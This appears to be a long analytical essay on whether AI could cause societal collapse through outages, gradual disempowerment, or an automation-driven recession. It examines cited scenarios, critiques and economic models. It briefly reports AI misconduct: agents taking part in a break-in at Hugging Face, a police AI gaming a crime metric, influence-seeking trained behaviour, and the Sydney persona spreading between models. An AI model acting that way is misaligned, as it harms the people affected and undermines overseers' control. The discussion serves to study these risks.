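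An outage at Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025 was closer to a cascade. By Amazon's account, two automatic processes interfered with each other and erased the address that other programs used to find a database service. The automatic system could not restore the address, so engineers did it by hand. The database recovered in about three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on it had developed their own problems, and the engineers had no established procedure for fixing one of them. The disruption lasted about 15 hours in total.

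AI services have failed too. In June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's processors off from their network, and users of its chatbot ChatGPT saw errors for much of a day. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and its competitor Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours and fixed everything within six.

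Copies of a model can also misbehave together while they are running. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face the month before.

The outages are good evidence that a small fault can stop services in many countries at once, and equally good evidence of fast recovery, since the main disruption lasted hours or days. But the people who repaired these systems and the staff who kept other services going still had the necessary skills. A society that had lost people with those skills might recover more slowly, so the record of fast recovery becomes less reassuring as dependence on AI grows.

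These failures were also easy to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If an AI system miscalculated pensions for two years without anyone noticing, officials would have to find out which records they could still trust, because restarting the system would not correct the past errors.

### Would backups and repairs be enough?

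An organisation can keep a second system ready in case the first one fails. This works well against a broken computer or a fire in one building, but badly against a fault in an AI model if the second system runs a copy of the same model. A backup needs to differ from the original in the part that fails, so it may have to be an older program, a model from another developer or a set of paper forms. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, which gives managers a reason to cut them.

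Competing suppliers provide some of this variety without anyone planning it. A company that can switch between two AI models in an afternoon would lose little if either failed. But the Cloudflare outage affected two competitors because both used Cloudflare. Rivals may also lack the capacity to take on all of a failed company's customers at once. A customer that has built its procedures around one model may need months to switch, so competition helps most when customers have tested switching beforehand.

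Many services kept running during the CrowdStrike failure because staff did the work by hand. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes, and doctors in England used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. The work was slower, so organisations had to decide what to postpone. This is strong evidence against the idea that a computer failure must stop everything. It is weaker evidence about how a workforce that has never done the job by hand would cope, and the skill studies are relevant to that case. Regular drills would preserve some of the ability to work manually and show managers how much of it staff had already lost.

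Governments can require such precautions. Since January 2025, for example, an EU law has required banks and other financial firms to test how they would cope with computer failures and to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations examine possible cascades before they put AI into critical settings, and that governments have emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Rules like these directly address the risk of dependence, because most steps in the scenario are slow and visible to an inspector. They can still fail if firms write plans that nobody practises, or if each regulator checks only its own industry and nobody counts how many industries use the same model.

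AI might also help with repairs. It can search logs and suggest fixes faster than a human team, and developers can often restore the previous version of a model, much as CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little over an hour. But if the repair system relies on the same model, data centre or network as the service it repairs, both may fail together, as the Machine and its Mending Apparatus do in Forster's "The Machine Stops". A repair tool that runs separately would avoid this, though engineers would still need to be able to judge its advice.

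None of these measures is certain to work, but not all of them have to. The argument succeeds only if the shared fault affects the backup as well as the main system, customers cannot switch, staff cannot improvise, and repairs fail. One strong trend could weaken several of these defences together. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, might remove spare staff, paper forms and second suppliers over the same ten years. Multiplying the chances of these failures as if they were independent would therefore be a mistake.

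### From a long outage to a lasting collapse

The step from a long outage to a lasting collapse has the least support. The outages described here ended within hours or days, but a collapse would have to last for years. Evidence about the first few days cannot settle what would happen in the third year, when people would have had time to retrain, replace the failed system or go back to simpler methods. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that failure to recover within a limited period does not show that the loss is permanent.

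People can relearn lost skills, some much faster than others. A council could train clerks in weeks to check benefit claims, while training an air traffic controller takes much longer. After a severe failure, a government would presumably put food, water, electricity and medical care first. It could bring back retired staff and ask countries that used different systems for help. These responses might be slow and unfair, and many people could die before they took effect, but they make a permanent breakdown much harder to explain.

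The argument is strongest if the failure is worldwide, if it stops electricity and water as well as office work, and if the repair manuals are stored in the systems that have failed. People might then flee the cities or die before anyone could relearn the work, which would worsen the shortage of skilled staff. This feedback loop is possible, but neither the studies of doctors and students nor the record of outages shows it happening. A separate argument is that people could lose influence by depending on AI even if every system kept working.

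Defenders of the dependence argument could make this last step more convincing by naming an essential service that takes longer to restore than people can survive without it. Electricity is perhaps the best candidate, because water pumps, food storage and most communications need it. Defenders would then have to show that the remaining engineers could not run even part of the grid by hand, and that outside help could not arrive in time.

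## Could gradual changes caused by AI add up to collapse?

The dependence argument requires an AI failure that lasts for months, but other writers think AI could ruin a society without one. Some describe many smaller harms that weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Others describe a society in which every system keeps working, but people gradually lose their say in what the systems do. AI could plausibly have either effect to some degree. Nobody has shown that the effects would keep building up until society collapsed, and much depends on how people respond.

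### Where the idea came from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought an AI catastrophe would probably look different from what people usually imagined, which was a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

*What failure looks like* has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes, and the AI might do so by discouraging people from reporting them. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour in AI systems that tend to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

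AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in a 2021 essay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, quote a later version that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In this scenario, companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually these companies form a closed loop that needs neither human workers nor human customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and people never agree on when to slow the process down.

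In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI and go extinct as a result. This is a personal judgement, and nobody has measured how close real companies are to forming the kind of loop that could lead to this.

### Many harms and one trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the version that ends in a visible collapse. She contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a build-up of smaller disruptions. Each disruption makes society less able to absorb a shock and recover, until some event causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm by itself.

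Her main example is a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

AI assistants manipulate people by tailoring propaganda to each person and adjusting it to their reactions. Convincing fakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, which makes it hard for people to agree on how to deal with other problems.

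Insecurity could take several forms. Criminals could break into household devices such as fridges and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories could use AI to make more dangerous germs. People might no longer be able to tell whether a document is real or a message is really from a friend, so they might not believe a genuine warning.

Surveillance spreads from authoritarian states to democracies. People censor themselves in case they are being watched, and they stop trusting their institutions. This gets worse as people lose their privacy and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. A government that hears less criticism is also less likely to discover its mistakes.

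Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a US-led bloc and one centred on China. Many households therefore have little to fall back on, and governments are less able to help one another.

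The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. The blackouts cause markets to crash, and people protest and riot. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail too. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

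In Kasirzadeh's general account, even a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society. The attack in her scenario is much larger, and it might cause a disaster even where institutions were healthy. The scenario follows only a weakened society, so it doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute. To find out, one could imagine the same attack on a society that had avoided those harms. If that society restored its electricity in two weeks and the weakened one could not do so in two years, the accumulated damage would explain the difference.

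She answers the objection that humanity survived earlier collapses much as Kemp does, by arguing that today's world is far more connected, and she cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can reach every country, but not that worldwide damage would be permanent, since governments continued to function and scientists produced vaccines within a year.

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He divides it into three claims that readers can assess separately: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, and the result will be bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

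To illustrate the second claim, suppose a power cut would disrupt a city for two days, and a false rumour that the tap water is poisoned would disrupt it for one. If both happen together, residents cannot check the rumour because their phones are dead, and the disruption might last ten days instead of three. But one harm can also reduce another. A cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week might persuade a government to require backups, which would limit the damage from a later, larger attack.

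Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. He focuses on harms and sets aside benefits, such as AI that helps cyber defenders more than attackers. This is reasonable because he only wants to show that the danger deserves study, much as engineers study how a space mission could fail. An argument that catastrophe is likely would also have to account for the benefits.

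### Losing influence while everything works

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their society without a triggering disaster. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. If AI does the work instead, the systems no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence over them weakens.

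In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is equal to about 70 per cent. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep humans in charge to lose business to firms that give AI more authority, because AI can work faster and developers can copy it cheaply. People would earn a smaller share of income, so their purchases would have less effect on what firms produce. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over. (Whether the loss of wages would also ruin the firms is a separate matter.)

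Harmful ideas have had a natural limit, because an idea that destroys its believers eventually has no one left to spread it. AI systems could pass ideas to one another, so a harmful idea might spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and other companies' models could then take on the same character with little prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another, but this pattern did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

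States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their income from sources such as oil, and so need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. These states are evidence for the argument, but there are exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps governments accountable. However, Norway still needs its people to work and to serve in its army, while the argument is about a state that needs them for neither.

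Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may fail to correct one another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people with AI.

Much of this could happen while life seemed to improve. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but gradually lose influence. The economy could grow, crime fall and elections continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing art than ever but remain marginal in the countries around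 them. Relative disempowerment alone would not be societal collapse.

In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet even their basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making things that only people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar path as a flowchart, in which more capable AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to live. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think this path could end in extinction. Human society could collapse this way while an economy run by machines kept growing.

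### Could mediocre AI do it?

Most of these accounts assume that AI becomes good enough to replace people in most work. In "Slopworld 2035", a story by the forum writer titotal, employers replace people with AI even though it is not good enough.

In one scenario, a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99 per cent of its architects and lets customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. A developer uses the chatbot to design an apartment block. The design has no boiler room, some rooms are too narrow to use, and the ventilation does not suit the climate, so black mould grows. The developer still makes a larger profit than usual because the design was so cheap. The tenants put up with the defects because a housing shortage leaves them with nowhere better to go. Vastum loses money, and investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve.

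The same happens in other professions, leaving fewer experts to correct the mistakes and fewer for the AI to learn from. Planes crash after employers lay off 90 per cent of air traffic controllers, and blackouts and shortages become common. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The long decline explains why anyone trusted the warning system, but the war would also have destroyed a well-run society.

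The writer supports the story with real cases of people trusting AI too much. Lawyers have filed court papers containing material that a chatbot invented, and an American eating disorders charity used a chatbot that gave users dieting advice. These cases are evidence that people overrate AI, but people also corrected the error. The first lawyer got into serious trouble, and the charity soon withdrew its chatbot.

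The writer considers the scenario very unlikely and expects a public backlash to bring in regulation long before the end. In the story, a small group of rich people prevents this by controlling politics and the media. Some of the story's examples of AI's weaknesses are out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since 2025. But the danger it describes requires only that people's confidence in AI grows faster than AI's abilities. That could happen at any level of ability, even if the AI has no bad aims.

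### Jedlička's critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual accounts portray society as far too passive. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only reinforcing feedback, and he identifies several ways people might change the course of events.

People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If a company blames AI for job cuts that were really caused by bad management, the public may still turn against AI. Such beliefs can unite people in unions, parties and protest movements. Textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier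 workers were.

He also expects countries to handle AI differently. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies. AI might therefore spread quickly in one place and slowly in another, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely. Merely expecting powerful AI might also lead people to stop its development before it arrives.

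His historical examples show that people resist, but not that they usually succeed. He accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also says that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that events might match the gradual accounts for years before unrest broke out. His critique therefore makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that society would be safe.

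Conflict can also cause a collapse. A civil war over AI might stop companies from using it and still destroy the government. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the riots after the blackout help prevent recovery.

### The same loop with and without a response

A small calculation shows how much depends on the response. Let *s* be the share of a country's important decisions that AI makes without human approval, and suppose it starts at 10 per cent. Companies that use AI earn more, spend some of the money on lobbying and win looser rules. As a result, AI's share grows each year by a fifth of its current size:

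*s* next year = 1.2 × *s*.

The share reaches 25 per cent after five years and 62 per cent after ten. By the thirteenth year AI makes every important decision.

Now suppose that people object. Through strikes, lawsuits and elections, they take back some of AI's decisions each year. The larger AI's share, the stronger the opposition, so the fraction they take back is equal to AI's current share:

*s* next year = (1.2 − *s*) × *s*.

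When AI makes 10 per cent of the decisions, people take back a tenth of them, and AI's share still grows a little. When it makes 20 per cent, they take back a fifth, which exactly cancels the growth. AI's share is about 18 per cent after ten years and never rises above 20 per cent.

Both calculations use only invented numbers and assume the same companies and technology. They differ only in the public's response, so Jedlička is right that leaving this response out of a scenario can determine its outcome.

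### How the gradual accounts could answer

Both papers appeared before Jedlička's critique but contain partial answers to it. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. She also allows for local recoveries, but expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken as the harms accumulate. So Jedlička overstates his case when he says that she uses only reinforcing feedback. Her paper does not establish how fast society's ability to correct itself would weaken, and she acknowledges that researchers still need ways to recognise when it is about to fail.

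Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that AI would weaken people's ability to resist. Automated security forces could predict unrest and stop it early. If some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries where citizens had the least influence might end up with the most powerful economies.

Their argument amounts to changing the second calculation. Suppose that people's power to take decisions back shrinks in proportion to the share of decisions they still make:

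*s* next year = (1.2 − *s* × (1 − *s*)) × *s*.

If people respond from the start, AI's share levels off at about 28 per cent. If they wait ten years, it reaches 62 per cent, but they can still bring it back down. If they wait eleven years, it reaches 74 per cent, and they no longer have enough influence to stop the rise. If their response is only half as strong, AI's share keeps rising no matter when they begin.

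Timing is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Until a government has automated its police and army, it depends on people who can strike or refuse orders, and mass unemployment would give those people a strong reason to act while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply would build on their own point that prosperity may hide the loss of influence. If people received a good income and better services, they might see little to protest about until protest no longer worked. Kasirzadeh could not use this reply, because the job losses and surveillance in her scenario would be obvious to everyone.

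She could instead reply that a scenario about failure can reasonably assume that people's responses fail. That would be fair if she offered the scenario as a stress test, but not as a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of GDP goes to labour and to AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. Researchers could also check how often institutions give up or restrict an AI system after people object, and whether they do so less often as they need fewer people. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers at the time.

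## Could AI that works well bring down the economy?

If companies replace many of their workers with AI, those workers will have less to spend, and the companies may lose customers. This argument assumes that AI does paid work well and cheaply, and that employers adopt it faster than people can find other income. This could plausibly cause a deep recession, but several things would slow the process, and nobody has convincingly explained how such a recession would lead to the collapse of a society.

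### A memo from June 2028

The best-known version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the financial research firm CitriniResearch on 22 February 2026. It is based on an idea by the investor Alap Shah and written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, looking back on the crisis. By then, in the scenario, unemployment in the United States has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. CitriniResearch calls this a scenario, not a prediction, and is certain that some of it will not happen.

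The scenario starts in the software industry. By late 2025 a competent programmer with AI tools can copy the core of a business program in weeks. Customers threaten to do this when they bargain, and one renews its contract at a 30 per cent discount. Many software companies also charge per user, so a client that dismisses 15 per cent of its staff cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software companies respond by dismissing their own staff and spending the savings on AI. Other employers with many office workers do the same.

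In 2027 the damage spreads to businesses that profit when customers are busy or forgetful. AI agents on people's phones compare every price, cancel unused subscriptions and look for cheaper insurance each year. They also avoid the 2 to 3 per cent fee on card payments. Shoppers save money, but delivery apps, travel sites and card companies lose revenue.

Dismissed office workers then cut their spending. In one example, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. So many others do the same that drivers' pay falls too. CitriniResearch says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Workers draw on their savings at first, so the problem doesn't show for two or three quarters. When sales do weaken,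 companies buy more AI to protect their profits and dismiss more workers. CitriniResearch calls this a negative feedback loop because its effects are bad, but the usual technical term for a loop that reinforces itself is positive feedback.

In the scenario, the losses then spread to lenders. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. When customers stop renewing, borrowers default, including the customer service company Zendesk, which defaults on a $5 billion loan. The funds had seemed safe because their investors could not suddenly withdraw. But much of the money came from life insurers that the fund managers had bought, and regulators now require those insurers to hold more capital against the loans. The insurers have to raise money or sell assets while prices are falling, and markets crash in November 2027.

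The last link is mortgages, on which Americans owe about $13 trillion. Lenders have assumed that borrowers will go on earning roughly what they earned when they took out the loan. Many of the loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start, whereas the loans in the memo were good until the borrowers' prospects changed. By June 2028 in the memo, house prices have fallen 11 per cent in a year in San Francisco and 9 per cent in Seattle. Missed payments are still well below the levels of 2008, so the imaginary writers fear a full mortgage crisis but don't report one. If it came, they would expect shares to fall about 57 per cent from their peak, as they did after 2007.

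Meanwhile the government collects less income tax just as more people need help. Politicians discuss payments to displaced workers, funded partly by a tax on AI computing, but cannot agree.

### What would turn a crisis into a collapse?

The memo describes an economic crisis rather than a societal collapse. American unemployment also reached 10 per cent in 2009. In 1933 about a quarter of the workforce had no job, thousands of banks had failed, and shares had lost more than 80 per cent of their value. But the government, the courts and most trade continued, and the country recovered. CitriniResearch makes the same distinction near the end of the memo: "repricing is not the same as collapse".

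The memo's crisis should in one respect be easier to survive than a long AI outage, because farms, power stations and factories still work and AI produces more than people did. Households lack money, which a government can give them. In the spring of 2020, the US Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. CitriniResearch replies that everyone expected the pandemic to end, while these workers might need support permanently, from a state whose tax revenue is shrinking. This is a serious political problem, but a country with plenty to distribute has more than one way to solve it.

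A writer whose scenario ends in societal collapse would have to explain why help failed to arrive for years, and why the shortage of money then stopped essential services. Perhaps cities that depend on income tax could no longer pay their police and water engineers, and unrest kept food out of the shops. Each step would have to happen even though the means to prevent it existed.

An economic crisis can also lead to disaster without society collapsing. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, where the state then became more powerful. Someone worried about mass unemployment therefore has good reason to fear dictatorship or war, even if they think collapse is unlikely.

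### What happened to share prices

On Monday 23 February, the first day of trading after publication, the S&P 500 fell about 1 per cent. American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, which the memo had named as victims, fell much further, and many news reports linked the losses to the memo.

But investors had other reasons to sell that day. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he had announced new ones over the weekend. IBM's shares fell about 13 per cent after the AI company Anthropic announced that its model could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that still brings IBM business. Fear of AI had also been pushing down software shares for weeks, and the memo mentions a software crash in the first quarter of 2026.

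The memo probably contributed to the losses of the companies it named, because news about tariffs does not explain why a card company and a delivery app fell so much more than the market. A fairer test would compare them with similar companies that the memo left out. The memo does not explain the whole day's fall, however. The losses show that investors took its story seriously, or expected other investors to, but they do not support its argument.

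### Does the loop have a brake?

CitriniResearch writes that the loop has "no natural brake". Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputed this in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published within days. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, because companies need time to reorganise. If every company tried to automate at once, demand for computing power would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. He also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were increasing at the time. In his view, a lasting slump would require very fast adoption, the replacement of almost all labour, little new investment and no government response.

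The price of computing is the least certain of these brakes. It would work if chips and electricity stayed scarce, but CitriniResearch imagines an AI agent that does the product manager's job for $200 a month. At that price, computing could become many times more expensive and still cost far less than her salary.

A more general objection is that the money workers lose goes to other people, who may spend it. In one of the memo's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million, but the AI supplier has gained $15 million. The company keeps the other $15 million as profit or gives it to customers through lower prices. The supplier pays engineers, builders and power companies, the shareholders spend or invest, and the customers have more money left for other things. Total spending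 falls only if these groups together spend less of the money than the dismissed workers did.

That could well happen, because rich people save a larger share of their income. But companies can borrow those savings to build things such as data centres. CitriniResearch's phrase "Ghost GDP", for output that appears in the statistics but never circulates, is misleading because somebody receives the income from everything a country sells. The phrase makes more sense as a claim that the income goes to people who spend little of it. Lower prices would not help everyone. A family with a fixed mortgage payment still owes the same amount after a pay cut, even if its groceries are cheaper.

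A rough calculation shows how strong the loop would have to be. Suppose workers lose $100 in wages, and benefits and new jobs replace $30 of it. They cut their spending by nine-tenths of the remaining $70, or $63. If companies respond to the lost sales by cutting wages in proportion, and wages make up 60 per cent of their costs, other workers lose about $38. The next round costs about $14, and the rounds continue to shrink. In total, workers lose:

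$100 / (1 − 0.378) = about $161.

A loss that grows by 61 per cent is serious but limited. It would grow without end only if each dollar of lost wages caused more than a dollar of further wage losses. Ordinary spending cuts can hardly do this, because people seldom cut their spending by more than the income they lost, and only part of that spending would have paid wages. Panic, bankruptcies and falling house prices could do it for a while, so the memo's argument depends on its credit and mortgage stages. It also depends on its claim that companies respond to weak sales by automating more. This is plausible for a company that must cut costs to survive. But weak sales also leave companies with idle staff, less cash to invest and job applicants who will accept lower pay, all of which make automation less attractive.

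CitriniResearch could reply that AI keeps improving, so a new $100 loss arrives before the effects of the last one have faded. The outcome then depends on whether new work and other income appear as fast as AI removes the old. For two centuries new work did eventually appear. CitriniResearch acknowledges this with the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for the next twenty years. But all those new jobs needed a person, and history would be a poor guide if AI could also do the next new jobs. This is the memo's best argument, and it depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything that displaced workers might turn to.

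Pay can also take decades to catch up with productivity. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. Many workers lived and died without a fair share of the gains from industrialisation. This is strong evidence against expecting pay to catch up quickly, but it doesn't support the memo's spiral, because British factories found buyers throughout those sixty years and production kept growing.

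### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by the economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might keep replacing workers with AI until they ruin their own market, even if their directors have read the memo. Each company keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but it shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors.

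The model has *N* identical companies in one industry. A worker does each task for a wage *w*, and AI could do it for *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Companies start with the easy ones, and *k* measures how fast the difficulty rises. A displaced worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

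*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*.

The companies divide the industry's sales equally, so the one that automated the task loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on automating until the difficulty of the next task cancels what it would gain. The share of tasks it automates is:

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*.

If the companies decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales. The share that would give them the highest total profit is:

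(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and they recover 30 per cent of lost wages. Then *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With ten companies and *k* equal to 1, each company automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5 per cent of its tasks. The best share for all of them together is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent. The model's other formulas give the effects on profits and pay:

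| | No automation | Companies decide together | Each company decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Change in profit per job, as a share of one wage | 0 | +6.1% | +1.2% |
| Workers' income, compared with no automation | 100% | 76% | 53% |

The companies lose about four-fifths of the profit that automation could have brought them by competing, and workers lose far more income. But no company can solve this alone. If nine companies automated 66.5 per cent of their tasks and the tenth stopped at 35 per cent, the tenth would lose 3.8 per cent of a wage per job, compared with a world without automation, because it would suffer from its competitors' layoffs and save less on its own costs. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each company would gain by breaking it.

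More competition makes the problem worse. A monopoly would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two companies would each automate 52.5 per cent, and a hundred would each automate nearly 70 per cent. The problem is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If all tasks were equally easy to automate and AI saved only 30 per cent of the wage, ten competing companies would all automate everything, and each would make less profit than before AI.

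Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a tax on profits nor a universal basic income would change the result, because these measures affect how much a company earns overall but not whether it gains by automating one more task. A tax on each automated task would work. In the example, the right tax is 0.315, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on competitors, and it reduces automation to 35 per cent of each company's tasks. Helping workers find good new jobs would also reduce the problem. If workers recovered 80 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30, companies would automate 69 per cent of their tasks, and the best share would be 60 per cent.

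The basic model covers one industry in one period, and assumes that wages do not change and that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that companies still automate too much. For instance, if owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, the companies in the example would automate about 64 per cent of their tasks. The model also measures incomes in money, so it understates what people gain when AI makes goods cheaper.

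Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because dismissed workers would buy less from all of them. This is less certain than they suggest, since owners could spend in one industry the profits they don't spend in another.

The model shows that companies may automate too much, but it doesn't show that the economy would collapse. In the example, people still do a third of the tasks, and companies earn slightly more than they did without AI. The model also doesn't contain the memo's spiral. Sales fall only once. A company's best choice doesn't depend on what its competitors do, so losing sales because of their layoffs doesn't lead it to automate more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". They suggest looking for falling profits in industries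 that are dismissing many workers, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

### The memo's autumn of 2026 and the real one

The memo includes dates and figures, so readers can already check its first few months against actual events. CitriniResearch did not offer the dates and figures as forecasts, but the comparison shows whether the loop has started in the way the memo describes.

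The most important claim concerns jobs. In the memo, an official report in October 2026 puts American job openings below 5.5 million, 15 per cent lower than a year earlier. There were actually 7.7 million openings that October, the most since May 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). Official figures in EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) show that this was 569,000 more than a year earlier. A report published in October would have covered an earlier month, but even the lowest figure of the year, in March, was 6.9 million.

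The memo describes about 1.7 unemployed people for every job opening. The real figure was about 0.9, since NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026) gives 1.1 openings for each unemployed person. CitriniResearch also expected openings to disappear mainly from office work, including finance, but financial activities accounted for three-quarters of October's increase in openings.

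The memo's forecast for share prices was more accurate. It had them rising until October, with the S&P 500 near 8,000 that month. The index stood at 7,727.60 on a late-October page, 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026), about 3 per cent below that level. The economy also grew at a strong annual rate of 4.3 per cent from July to September, helped by investment in AI. But anyone who expected the AI boom to continue would have predicted the same. The memo differs from that view in its forecast for workers, which has been wrong so far.

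ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, is a more complicated case. In the memo, growth in its new contracts slows from 23 to 14 per cent in the third quarter because its clients are laying off staff, and its shares fall 18 per cent. In reality, the shares also fell 18 per cent in the hours after the company published its results, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026). Schneider, Köhler and colleagues (2026) reported in *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet* that the shares closed the next day down almost 27 per cent.

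The match is striking, but the reasons were largely different. Asianet Newsable attributes the disappointing profit largely to the cost of buying the security firm Armis. The memo was right about investors' fears, as they did worry that AI would undermine the way software companies make money, according to UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026). ServiceNow (2026) reported that its subscription revenue had grown 21 per cent, and it raised its sales target for AI products from $1 billion at the start of the year to $1.7 billion. Subscription revenue reflects contracts that customers signed earlier, so it could hide a recent slowdown in new sales. The company also expected growth in the contracted revenue due over the next year to slow from 20.5 to 18.5 per cent, partly because some customers had renewed early. None of this shows that clients were cancelling licences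 because they had dismissed their staff.

In the memo's scenario, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds also falls from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent over about four months, as investors begin to expect weaker spending. That period runs into early 2027, so it is too soon to judge the claim.

### Has AI reduced employment?

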